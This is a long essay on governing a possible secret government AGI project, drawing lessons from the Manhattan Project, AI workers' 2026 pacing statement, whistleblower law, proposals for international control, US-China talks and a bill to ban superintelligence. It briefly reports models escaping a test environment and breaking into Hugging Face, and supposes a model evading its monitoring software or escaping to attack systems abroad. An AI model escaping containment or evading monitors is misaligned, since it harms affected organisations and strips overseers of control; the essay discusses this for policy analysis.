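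Congress would have to keep members outside the new committee from voting on trust, as they did under the old one. It could require the new committee to publish regular unclassified reports on the existence, purpose, cost and known dangers of any government AGI project, while keeping weights and designs secret. It could also give project staff a legal right to bring concerns to the committee without their superiors' permission. A president could still claim the right to withhold some information, and the committee would need the power to cut off funding to win that dispute.

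The next Congress may be more prepared for this than the last one. Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 to investigate the technology companies' dealings with the administration. Some members already want to go much further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The new members take their seats in early January 2027, about four weeks before the Super Intelligence Force is due to report to the President.

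## Warnings from AI workers and proposals for international control of AI

Unlike the Met Lab scientists, who had to send their objections through the Army, people who build AI can publish theirs. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies released a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the United States government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the work.

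### Who signed, and what followed

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach alarmed people inside and outside the companies, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The number of signers soon reached 1,293, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*.

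The signatories were a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a blog post by thezvi, estimated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. These percentages are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn, and many of the employees who did not sign may never have seen the statement.

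The drafters chose words that people with different fears could accept. They asked for the means to slow down without asking for a slowdown, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought they had played down the danger. He said that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing would close it, and would not begin a statement by praising the commutes it could offer. Szilard similarly toned down his petition in July 1945 and gained only a few signatures, while the drafters of 2026 gained the support of the companies.

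OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Axios (2026) reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

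The government's response was mixed. In September, Trump met with the companies, signed the voluntary White House accord, and agreed to talks with China. But at a summit in November he declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some people did not wait for the government. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, they urged the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves and let third parties verify it.

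### How far the likeness to 1945 goes

Szilard's petition ended up in a secret file, and its signers never got a hearing. Anyone could read the 2026 statement, with its signers' names, on the day it came out, and the President met some of them within weeks. By late November, however, the government had not announced a program to build the tools the signers wanted.

The two petitions differ in the signers' relationship to their superiors. Groves did not sign Szilard's petition, but Amodei signed this one and OpenAI helped write it. The signers were asking the government to restrain every competitor at once, with their employers' approval, more than they were asking it to overrule their employers. A company near the front has commercial reasons to like that idea, since a common limit would remove the pressure to race while preserving the company's position. This doesn't make the fear insincere,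 but it makes the number of signatures weaker evidence of dissent than it looks.

The closer counterparts to Szilard are the employees who backed a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) names two, both at companies that are trying to build it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path.

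### What the law protects

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal.

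California has since addressed part of the problem with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk," defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company.

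If a tester in California finds that a new model evades the software that monitors it, and her manager schedules the release anyway, she can take her evidence to the state attorney general or a federal authority. But the act protects only people whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed the same thing might not qualify. It also does not protect the tester if she goes to a newspaper.

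There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI whistleblower bill in 2025. After the 2026 statement, Fist, Khan and colleagues still urged Congress in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* to legislate these protections and rules on reporting incidents. They work with the Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington.

### The same appeal inside a classified project

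If an intelligence agency ran an AGI project, its testers would be covered by the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The act lets an employee or contractor take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, who has fourteen days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. A tester with proof that officials were hiding an accident could use this route, which Szilard did not have.

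She could not use it to argue that the project should slow down. The statute excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters," which describes both Szilard's petition and the request in Pacing the Frontier. The route can also fail for complaints that qualify. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's call with the president of Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks after Justice Department lawyers disagreed. Jay Clayton, who now holds that office, also leads the Super Intelligence Force.

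A mass appeal from inside a secret project would be harder still. The 2026 signers knew about the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had announced it and Hugging Face had reported it to the police. Officials could classify a similar breach there, and other staff might never hear of it. Unlike employees of rival companies, cleared workers on separate tasks would need permission to compare notes. Publishing a thousand names would reveal who worked on the project and how large it was.

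The right to take concerns to a joint select committee would fix some of this problem if it covered objections to policy. But the public still would not hear those objections, and legislators who heard them in secret could not easily use public opinion against the President.

### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons from the Baruch Plan

Workers can ask for international control of AI, but governments have to create it. They have tried once before with a comparable technology, nuclear weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by historian Waqar Zaidi and political scientist Allan Dafoe, examines that attempt from 1944 to 1951 and draws six lessons from it. The events of 2026 fit some of these lessons better than others.

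1. **Radical schemes can win broad support, but the support may be tenuous and cynical.** Byrnes liked the United Nations route partly for the delay it brought. Companies that now endorse pacing are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the capacity to go faster.

2. **Secrecy will probably play an important part, and perhaps a harmful one.** In 1946 few of the people arguing about American bombs knew how many there were. Secrecy about AI is mostly commercial. Fist and colleagues write that much of the best information about automated AI research remains inside company walls.

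3. **The public can influence governments, often in favor of cooperation, but it is poorly informed and open to manipulation.** The 1945 polls on keeping the secret of the bomb bear out the second half of this better than the first.

4. **Technical experts may be critical, but they need political skill.** Oppenheimer shaped the American plan through Acheson's committee, while Szilard got nowhere with Byrnes. Judged by this lesson, the careful wording that Soares disliked was a strength.

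5. **Policy is likely to look more like "muddling through" than grand strategy.** The order of steps in the American plan stayed open until Baruch's speech.

6. **Cooperation may be risky, and there may be many obstacles to success.** A country that stops first, or lets foreigners inspect it first, can lose by doing so.

The study is limited as a guide because it covers only one attempt, which failed. A history of inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would include more successes and might lead to different lessons. The study's lessons also don't establish which obstacle was decisive. If Stalin would have refused any plan, cleverer scientists and a better-informed public would not have saved this one. Zaidi and Dafoe mostly say what "may" happen, which suits the evidence. Their lessons are more useful for preparing negotiators than for predicting whether China or the United States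 would sign an agreement.

### Two designs for an international body

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would instead prohibit anyone from building superintelligence. An international coalition would monitor the computing power needed to build it.

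| Test | MAGIC | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Member states jointly support one laboratory | No common laboratory; large groups of AI chips move to monitored sites |
| Verification | Members ban advanced AI development everywhere else, by methods still to be worked out | Inspectors track chips and check what they compute |
| Stages | None set out | The United States and China lead, and accept the same limits |
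| Enforcement | A moratorium, with its detailed rules left for later | Pressure on countries that refuse, with force as the last resort |

MAGIC resembles the authority that Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants designed in 1946, which would have had the sole right to study atomic explosives. They planned to guard against seizure by spreading the plants among many nations, but MAGIC would concentrate the most dangerous work in one laboratory, in a single host country. If the host government seized the laboratory, it could copy a finished system's weights, whereas a government that seized a uranium plant would still have needed months to make a bomb. The proposal expressly sets aside whether governments would accept the moratorium and what laws would enforce it, so it doesn't address the disputes over timing and punishment that sank the Baruch Plan.

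Scher and colleagues wrote those parts in detail. Their treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. It would require governments to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a data center chip from that year, and move it to a monitored site. An unregistered group would break the treaty regardless of its use. The consultants of 1946 had proposed the same rule for any uranium mine outside the authority they proposed.

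Sixteen such chips cost roughly half a million dollars and fit in two servers, which are much harder to find than a uranium enrichment plant. Inspectors could track new chips from the few factories that make them, most of which are in Taiwan, but companies and governments already own millions. Limits based on computing power also weaken as programmers learn to get the same ability from less of it. Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology, so that parties could check an agreement without trusting each other. Without that technology, MIRI's limits would depend largely on the parties keeping their promises.

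Both designs also leave open whom the body would answer to. A country that never joined MAGIC would have to live with whatever the members built. The draft treaty would let coalition members use force against a country that had not signed it, and Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably object that others had made that decision. But a system that escaped control in one country would endanger every country, so a country that refuses to take part also puts its neighbors at risk.

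Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an international standards body to set protocols for new models. Gold reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea. Such a body would be easier to create because it would own nothing and forbid little. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the 2026 statement but warned that control works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

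### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On September 25, 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Trump in Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions of the announcement. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and expected the next exchange "by November," while the Chinese State Council called them the AI Dialogue and said "in November."

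Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he applied this first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations, a narrower wording that might not cover individual drone strikes.

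VOA reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi asked the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control," which is broader and vaguer than the understanding. In 2024 Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden on a narrower commitment, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

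All of this falls short of the international control proposed in 1946. It is closer to the early conversation Bohr wanted in 1944 and the direct approach to Moscow that Stimson advised. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the July statement, argued that the United States and China would be enough to start with, according to thezvi. Talks also require little of either government, and the incident channel could prevent a serious mistake if an AI agent escaped in one country and attacked systems in the other. But the two governments have so far not agreed to limit the building of more capable systems or the pace of the work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

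### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times dates the launch to September 23, while MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives September 3. The earlier date is probably an error, since the Associated Press received the bill before its release.

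A bill introduced by Sanders and Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that stop superintelligence everywhere.

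The bill's scope depends on how it defines the AI it prohibits. The press release describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The summary that MeriTalk quotes covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the second definition, the bill would also ban AGI. According to the press release, the prohibition applies to any "person or entity." If that includes federal agencies, the bill would outlaw a government-led AGI project before one existed.

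After the Democrats won majorities in November, Sanders called on them to pass the ban and the pause, and Representative Ansari wrote that it "can't wait until 2027," according to Common Dreams. Republicans still hold majorities in the current Congress, and any bill it does not pass by early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Trump opposes measures of this kind, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The bill is therefore very unlikely to become law before 2029, though hearings on it could put questions about a government project on the record.

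### What the public has been asked

Pollsters are asking Americans about superintelligence before anyone has built it, when a refusal could still make a difference, whereas they asked about the atomic bomb after it had destroyed two cities.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 U.S. adults | How, if at all, superhuman AI should go ahead | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% preferred fast, unregulated development |
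| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 U.S. adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a statement demanding a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in." *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, put the number of signatories at over 50,000. In the institute's poll, the 64 percent who opposed developing superintelligence now included both people who would accept it one day and people who never would. The Special Competitive Studies Project is more worried about losing to China, which makes the 80 percent support for AI safety rules in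 its Gallup survey more striking, although Gallup asked about AI in general and few people oppose safety rules in the abstract. In the same survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Both surveys predate the breaches of 2026. Townhall cites newer surveys, including a September poll in which a majority, including Trump voters, favored an immediate halt to superintelligence. It doesn't give the poll's sponsor or wording, so the result is hard to weigh. The wording could matter a great deal, because people who want to halt work on AI that might destroy humanity may still want better chatbots.

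Together, the two surveys suggest that many Americans want both safety rules and a lead over other countries. Americans held a similar mixture of views about the hydrogen bomb in March 1950. Polls don't authorize or forbid a program, but they make it harder for officials to claim that the public would approve of a secret one if it knew.

### Whether openness costs the lead

The main objection to open appeals and offers of international control is that rivals will use the delay to catch up. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give the lead to China, where models that anyone can download are catching up. Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. On this view, a government that invites its scientists to debate the pace of work, or offers to share control, shows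 its rival that it may hesitate.

An appeal like the July statement reveals almost no secrets. It contains no designs, and its signers propose to keep working until others agree to slow down too. Its one disclosure, that the companies expect to automate AI research soon, was already public. The wartime argument for secrecy was for hiding a program's existence, but it is public knowledge that American companies are building AI.

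Offers of control are harder to assess. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, told Common Dreams that the danger affects everyone, that China is also concerned, and that giving up on diplomacy early is "a loser attitude." Xi's words in Shenzhen are some evidence that China is concerned. But a Chinese leader who intended to race would have reason to say the same thing, so American negotiators would need inspections as well as statements.

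Fist and colleagues accept the premise about the lead but want to extend that lead, because a country well ahead has more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Baruch's timetable rested on much the same reasoning, and the Soviet Union saw the timetable as a plan to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. Beijing may see chip restrictions the same way. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centers abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected.

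The objection is strongest against Sanders and Casar's ban bill, which would stop American companies first and send diplomats to seek agreements afterwards. The United States would then have less to offer in return for a Chinese pause, and export controls might not hold China back for long. Stimson's proposal of September 1945, under which both sides would stop together, was a middle course between the bill and Baruch's plan, which put American sacrifice last. For AI, Stimson's approach would require American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centers and a reliable way to tell a training run from ordinary use. Engineers have not yet finished the tools for this, and the signers asked the government to help develop them.

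## When a secret national program can be legitimate

Engineers have not finished the tools that would let two governments check each other's AI work, so a government that built AGI today would be deciding for other countries without an agreement with them. If it worked in secret, it would also be deciding for its own citizens without asking them. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about when a government may make such decisions, and the nuclear cases are a good test of their arguments.

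### The cases compared

| Decision | Who authorized it, and did they know what it was? | Whom did they leave out? | Could objections reach them? | Did they consult people abroad? | Could anyone review and reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the atomic bomb, 1941–45 | Roosevelt, who knew; Congress, which paid without knowing, apart from a few leaders | Nearly all of Congress, partly to avoid a debate | Rarely; most workers did not know the purpose | Britain and Canada took part; the Soviet Union learned from spies | Congress could from 1946, when the bomb was no longer a secret |
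| Using it, 1945 | Truman, who may have misunderstood the target | Congress, the public and most of the scientists | In part; Szilard's petition went into a secret file | Britain consented | Truman halted further attacks after two cities |
| British atomic bomb, 1947 | Six ministers, who knew | The rest of the Cabinet, and Parliament for 16 months | Attlee shut out two likely opponents | No | Parliament could, but did not know the cost |
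| American hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Truman, who knew | The public, until a senator's slip | Yes, through official committees | No | Congress could, but Truman kept his March order secret |
| British hydrogen bomb, 1954–55 | The full Cabinet | Parliament and the public, until the announcement | Yes, in Cabinet and then in the Commons | No | Yes, before the first test |
| Swedish bomb, 1954–68 | Government, parties and parliament | The public, about the extent of research | Yes | Sweden built no weapon | Yes |

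The danger a country faced does not explain how many people its leaders excluded from these decisions. Stimson briefed seven leaders of Congress during a world war, while Attlee told Parliament nothing for sixteen months in peacetime. A more powerful weapon did not require leaders to consult fewer people either. Churchill took the hydrogen bomb to his whole Cabinet, and announcing it revealed nothing about its design. He had less to hide than Attlee because it was already known that Britain had atomic bombs, but Attlee could still have consulted his Cabinet.

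People abroad have had almost no formal say in other countries' nuclear weapons programs. The only exception is Britain, which had a say in another country's decision to use the bomb, but not in whether to build it.

### Emergency prerogative

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic defense of acting first and explaining later. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that the executive needs a power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it," because legislators cannot foresee everything and are often too slow. He called this power prerogative. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading.

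Locke put two limits on this power. It lasts only "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled," and the people afterwards judge whether the ruler used it for their good or their harm.

Roosevelt's spending on bomb research in 1941 fits Locke's argument best. He used small sums that Congress had left to his discretion, he had reason to fear Germany, and he could still have abandoned everything he had built. The British decision of 1947 fits it least, because Parliament was sitting and the country was at peace. Locke's excuse gradually stopped applying to the Manhattan Project itself. Congress sat for most of 1942, and in February 1944 Stimson explained the whole project to its leaders in a single meeting.

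Secrecy also undermines the public judgment that Locke relied on. He thought people usually accept prerogative because they can see that it serves them. If a ruler pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading, the neighbors can see the rubble and ask whether there was really a fire, but people can't accept or resent a program they have never heard of.

He also wrote that the reigns of good princes were "always most dangerous to the liberties of their people," because worse successors claimed the same powers as a right. Something similar happened with the black budget, which began as Roosevelt's response to Hitler and became an ordinary way to pay for intelligence work.

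### Consent through a few elected leaders

Defenders also say that a few elected leaders can consent for everyone else, since telling all of Congress would be like telling the enemy. A good example of the risk is Representative Andrew May, who later sponsored the War Department's atomic energy bill. In June 1943 he told reporters that American submarines were surviving because Japanese depth charges exploded too close to the surface. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes in a review of Gabriel Schoenfeld's book *Necessary Secrets* that May faced no consequences.

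The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's role in the hydrogen bomb debate best supports this defense. Congress had created the committee by public law, so every member could vote on whether eighteen colleagues should hold atomic secrets for the rest. The committee had its own staff, and its chairman argued his case to Truman before Truman decided. The defense is weakest for the 1944 briefings. The House had elected Sam Rayburn to run its business but had never considered whether he could approve a new kind of weapon on its behalf.

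Even the Joint Committee solved only part of the problem. Sagar (2007) argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that elections are a poor check on representatives who misuse their trust when voters lack the information to judge what officials have done. A Connecticut voter in 1950 could know that Senator McMahon chaired the committee, but not what he had urged the President to build on the basis of information he got there.

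### Ratification after the fact

The law on agents offers a useful standard for ratification. Suppose a shop assistant signs a lease without permission and the owner later accepts it. Courts generally hold the owner to the lease only if she knew the important facts when she accepted it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 comes closest to meeting this standard, because members of Congress knew about the bomb and could still choose who would run the program. Public approval of the Hiroshima bombing is the weakest case, because the people Gallup polled knew little and could no longer refuse.

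In *Deep Secrecy*, the law professor David Pozen (2010) imagines that the Central Intelligence Agency plots to kill a foreign prime minister and the public learns of the plot immediately after the killing. He thinks it is reasonable to treat the plot as thoroughly secret anyway, because people heard about it too late to influence it. Truman announced the atomic bomb sixteen hours after first using it, also too late for anyone who objected to influence that decision.

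### Outcome legitimacy

In *Necessary Secrets*, Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project as necessary for national survival. If self-preservation is a democratic government's most basic task, the project's benefits can outweigh the harm to accountability.

Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, examines this defense in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. She reconstructs it as a rule that citizens have a right to hold officials to account until a threat to the country passes a threshold of seriousness that overrides the right. She objects that whenever an unforeseen threat appears, officials can argue that the rule was not designed for it and that the threshold should be lower, and after enough exceptions the right no longer restrains them.

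The wartime record is consistent with her worry. Project leaders kept their work secret from Congress because of Germany. When Germany surrendered, they kept it secret because of Japan, and after Japan surrendered, Groves tried to keep Szilard's petition secret because it would embarrass the project.

Mokrosinska also borrows the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an act and vindicating it. An official can *justify* an act by giving reasons for it that are available beforehand. An act is *vindicated* when it lacked such a justification but people, all things considered, have no reason to regret it afterwards. Owen holds that vindication does not make the act right in retrospect, so we may be glad that someone did it and still think it was wrong.

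Roosevelt started the atomic bomb project out of fear of a German bomb, but people who say the project was worth it usually point to Japan's surrender, which nobody in 1942 had offered as the reason for building the bomb.

Japan's surrender is still the best support for the argument that results can justify a secret weapons program. The hydrogen bomb is the hardest case for that argument because nobody knows when to judge its results. No country has used one in war, and fear of them may have prevented wars, but the weapons still exist, and a single use or accident could change the judgment.

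Good results from the bomb also don't show that the secrecy was beneficial. Hudson Institute's *American Declassified*, a review of Frederick Schwarz's book on government secrecy, accepts his observation that strict secrecy slowed the project and may have prolonged the war. If so, someone who defends the bomb because it ended the war should count the secrecy as a harm.

### Kant's test, and secrets about secrets

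Immanuel Kant proposed the *publicity test* in *Perpetual Peace* in 1795. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle is "incompatible with publicity." Under this test, a government should ask whether its plan could survive an announcement to the people it affects, but it does not have to make that announcement.

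Attlee's choice of ministers in January 1947 supports Kant's objection most clearly. If he left out Dalton and Cripps because they were likely to object, he could hardly have announced that reason. But Kant's test rules out too much when the people affected include an enemy. The Manhattan Project in 1942 had to be kept secret from Germany, as did the date of the Normandy landings, and few people think the project or the landings were wrong for that reason.

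The political theorist Dennis Thompson kept most of Kant's idea without condemning every military secret. He pointed out that the conflict lies within democracy itself, because citizens may want a policy that would fail if everyone knew its details. As *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* summarizes him, Thompson thinks secrecy is justified when it is necessary and there is "second order publicity about first order secrecy." This means the government may hide a policy's contents if citizens know that it keeps secrets of this kind and have been able to debate the rules for keeping them.

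The owners of the apartment building might vote to let the manager keep the alarm code to himself. They would know that there is a code and why they can't have it. They don't know about the propane tank, so they can't ask about it. Thompson and Amy Gutmann called the first kind of secret *shallow* and the second *deep*. Citizens can demand that the government disclose a shallow secret, but with a deep secret they depend entirely on the officials who keep it.

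Pozen thinks most state secrets fall between deep and shallow. He judges their depth by how many people know of them, what kinds of people they are, how much they know, and how early they learn it. The Manhattan Project was not as deep as it could have been, since tens of thousands of workers knew they were working on something secret. It was deep by the other three measures, because almost everyone who understood the project worked for it, few workers knew its purpose, and the first leaders of Congress heard about it in its third year.

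A defender could reply that Americans had declared war and expected the Army to develop new weapons in secret. Pozen grants that the secret was shallow if it was that the government had a weapons program, but deep if it was that the government was building an atomic bomb. To choose between these descriptions, he asks whether what people knew gave them meaningful notice of what they did not know. Hardly anyone in 1943 could have guessed from ordinary weapons research that one airplane would soon destroy a city.

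Congress could have met Thompson's conditions in 1942 without helping Germany. An open law could have allowed the President to develop new weapons in secret, named a bipartisan committee with its own scientists to oversee the work, and required him to ask for renewal every year. German intelligence would have learned only that the United States, like every country at war, was developing new weapons. The committee's most important job would have been to notice when the secret work went beyond anything voters could have had in mind.

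### Guardians, presidents and people abroad

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, used the word *guardianship* for rule by a qualified few. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had let decisions about nuclear weapons pass to such a group without ever choosing to. He did not deny that experts know more about bombs, but he argued that these decisions also require judgments about which risks to run and whose lives to put first, and that expertise in physics or strategy does not make anyone better at those judgments. He also distinguished delegating a decision, which people can take back, from giving up control of it.

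The Interim Committee is the best evidence for Dahl's argument. Its Scientific Panel endorsed the direct military use of the bomb, then said in the same letter that it had no special competence in political, social and military problems. The *Fortune* poll of autumn 1945 weakens his case, because the public seemed readier to bomb cities than the Met Lab scientists were, and the scientists were much closer to being guardians. Dahl's defenders can answer that the guardians had decided what the public knew. Dahl later suggested a fairer test of public judgment, in which about a thousand randomly chosen citizens would study an issue for a year.

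Garry Wills and Elaine Scarry objected on constitutional grounds. Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project became the model for the modern presidency, with its secret funds, classified information and habit of acting without Congress. Scarry argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. A president also needs very few people to fight a nuclear war, whereas a conventional war requires the cooperation of millions of soldiers and citizens, who can refuse.

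Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, from anywhere on Earth. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit this authority for a first strike, polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. The need to respond quickly to an incoming attack may justify letting one person order retaliation, but it does not explain why one person should be able to order a first strike.

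Scarry and Wills are most convincing about the launch order and less convincing when they trace the whole modern presidency to Los Alamos. Congress did not simply lose its power over the bomb, because in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 it created a powerful committee and left the use of the weapons to the President. Presidents have also gained war powers for reasons unrelated to the bomb. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a declaration of war, and they fought with conventional weapons.

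People abroad have a different complaint, since no reform of Congress would give them a vote. Three weeks after the bombings, critics were already objecting to Truman's claim that the United States would act as a trustee for the new force. According to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, the physicist J. D. Bernal, a British Communist, replied that the decision belonged to all humanity, not to one government. Bernal's party was loyal to Moscow, which was working on its own bomb, but his objection is a good one, because beneficiaries can usually sue a trustee and the world had no such remedy against Truman.

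The people of Bikini, who lost their home to American weapons tests, are the strongest case for the complaint that those affected did not consent. The deadlock over the Baruch Plan is the hardest case to reconcile with a consent requirement, because if every affected country must consent, any one government can block a decision, as the Soviet Union blocked international control in 1948.

Pozen holds that a government owes less information to foreigners than to its own citizens, even when a policy harms foreigners more. That seems right for the details of a weapon, but it doesn't settle whether a government may endanger people without hearing from them. The strongest objection is that those people are owed consultation and a fair share of protection, though not a veto. The United States could have consulted its allies in 1942 about a weapon that would change the world for all of them, but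 it consulted only Britain and Canada.

### Critics of the comparison with AI

Officials often compare AI to the atomic bomb. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy. She thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

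Gibbons accepts one part of the analogy, the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. Company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei decide whether to release AI that could eventually harm millions of people. But she notes that a missile launched on a president's order kills within half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. She also quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a powerful general tool to the public.

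The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comfort people take from the Manhattan Project analogy. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) observes that people facing an uncertain future look for a story whose ending they can live with. The Manhattan Project is such a story, since its scientists helped win a war and the arms race that followed has not destroyed the world. People who tell it also tend to say less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

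Tooze's main argument is about money. He writes that today's technology runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering," and cites a colleague's point that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. In a *Financial Times* column, he adds that the main actors now are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, people suspect them of protecting their market position. He also notes that the kind of catastrophe people now fear from AI became a risk in the nuclear arms race only with the hydrogen bomb.

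Tooze is right that stopping would cost more people money today, though he makes the bomb project sound easier to stop than it was. By 1944 the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were already a strong reason to finish. With AI, company investors also have a financial interest in continuing, even before the government has decided anything.

### Five differences between AGI and the bomb

Roosevelt's advisers feared Germany, which was at war with half of Europe. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, which are not at war. An emergency of the kind Locke described is therefore much harder to claim. The evidence of urgency is also weak. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, argues that the figures on who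 is ahead come from companies that profit from the race. Vannevar Bush also lacked good evidence about Germany's progress, but he had no financial stake in the outcome.

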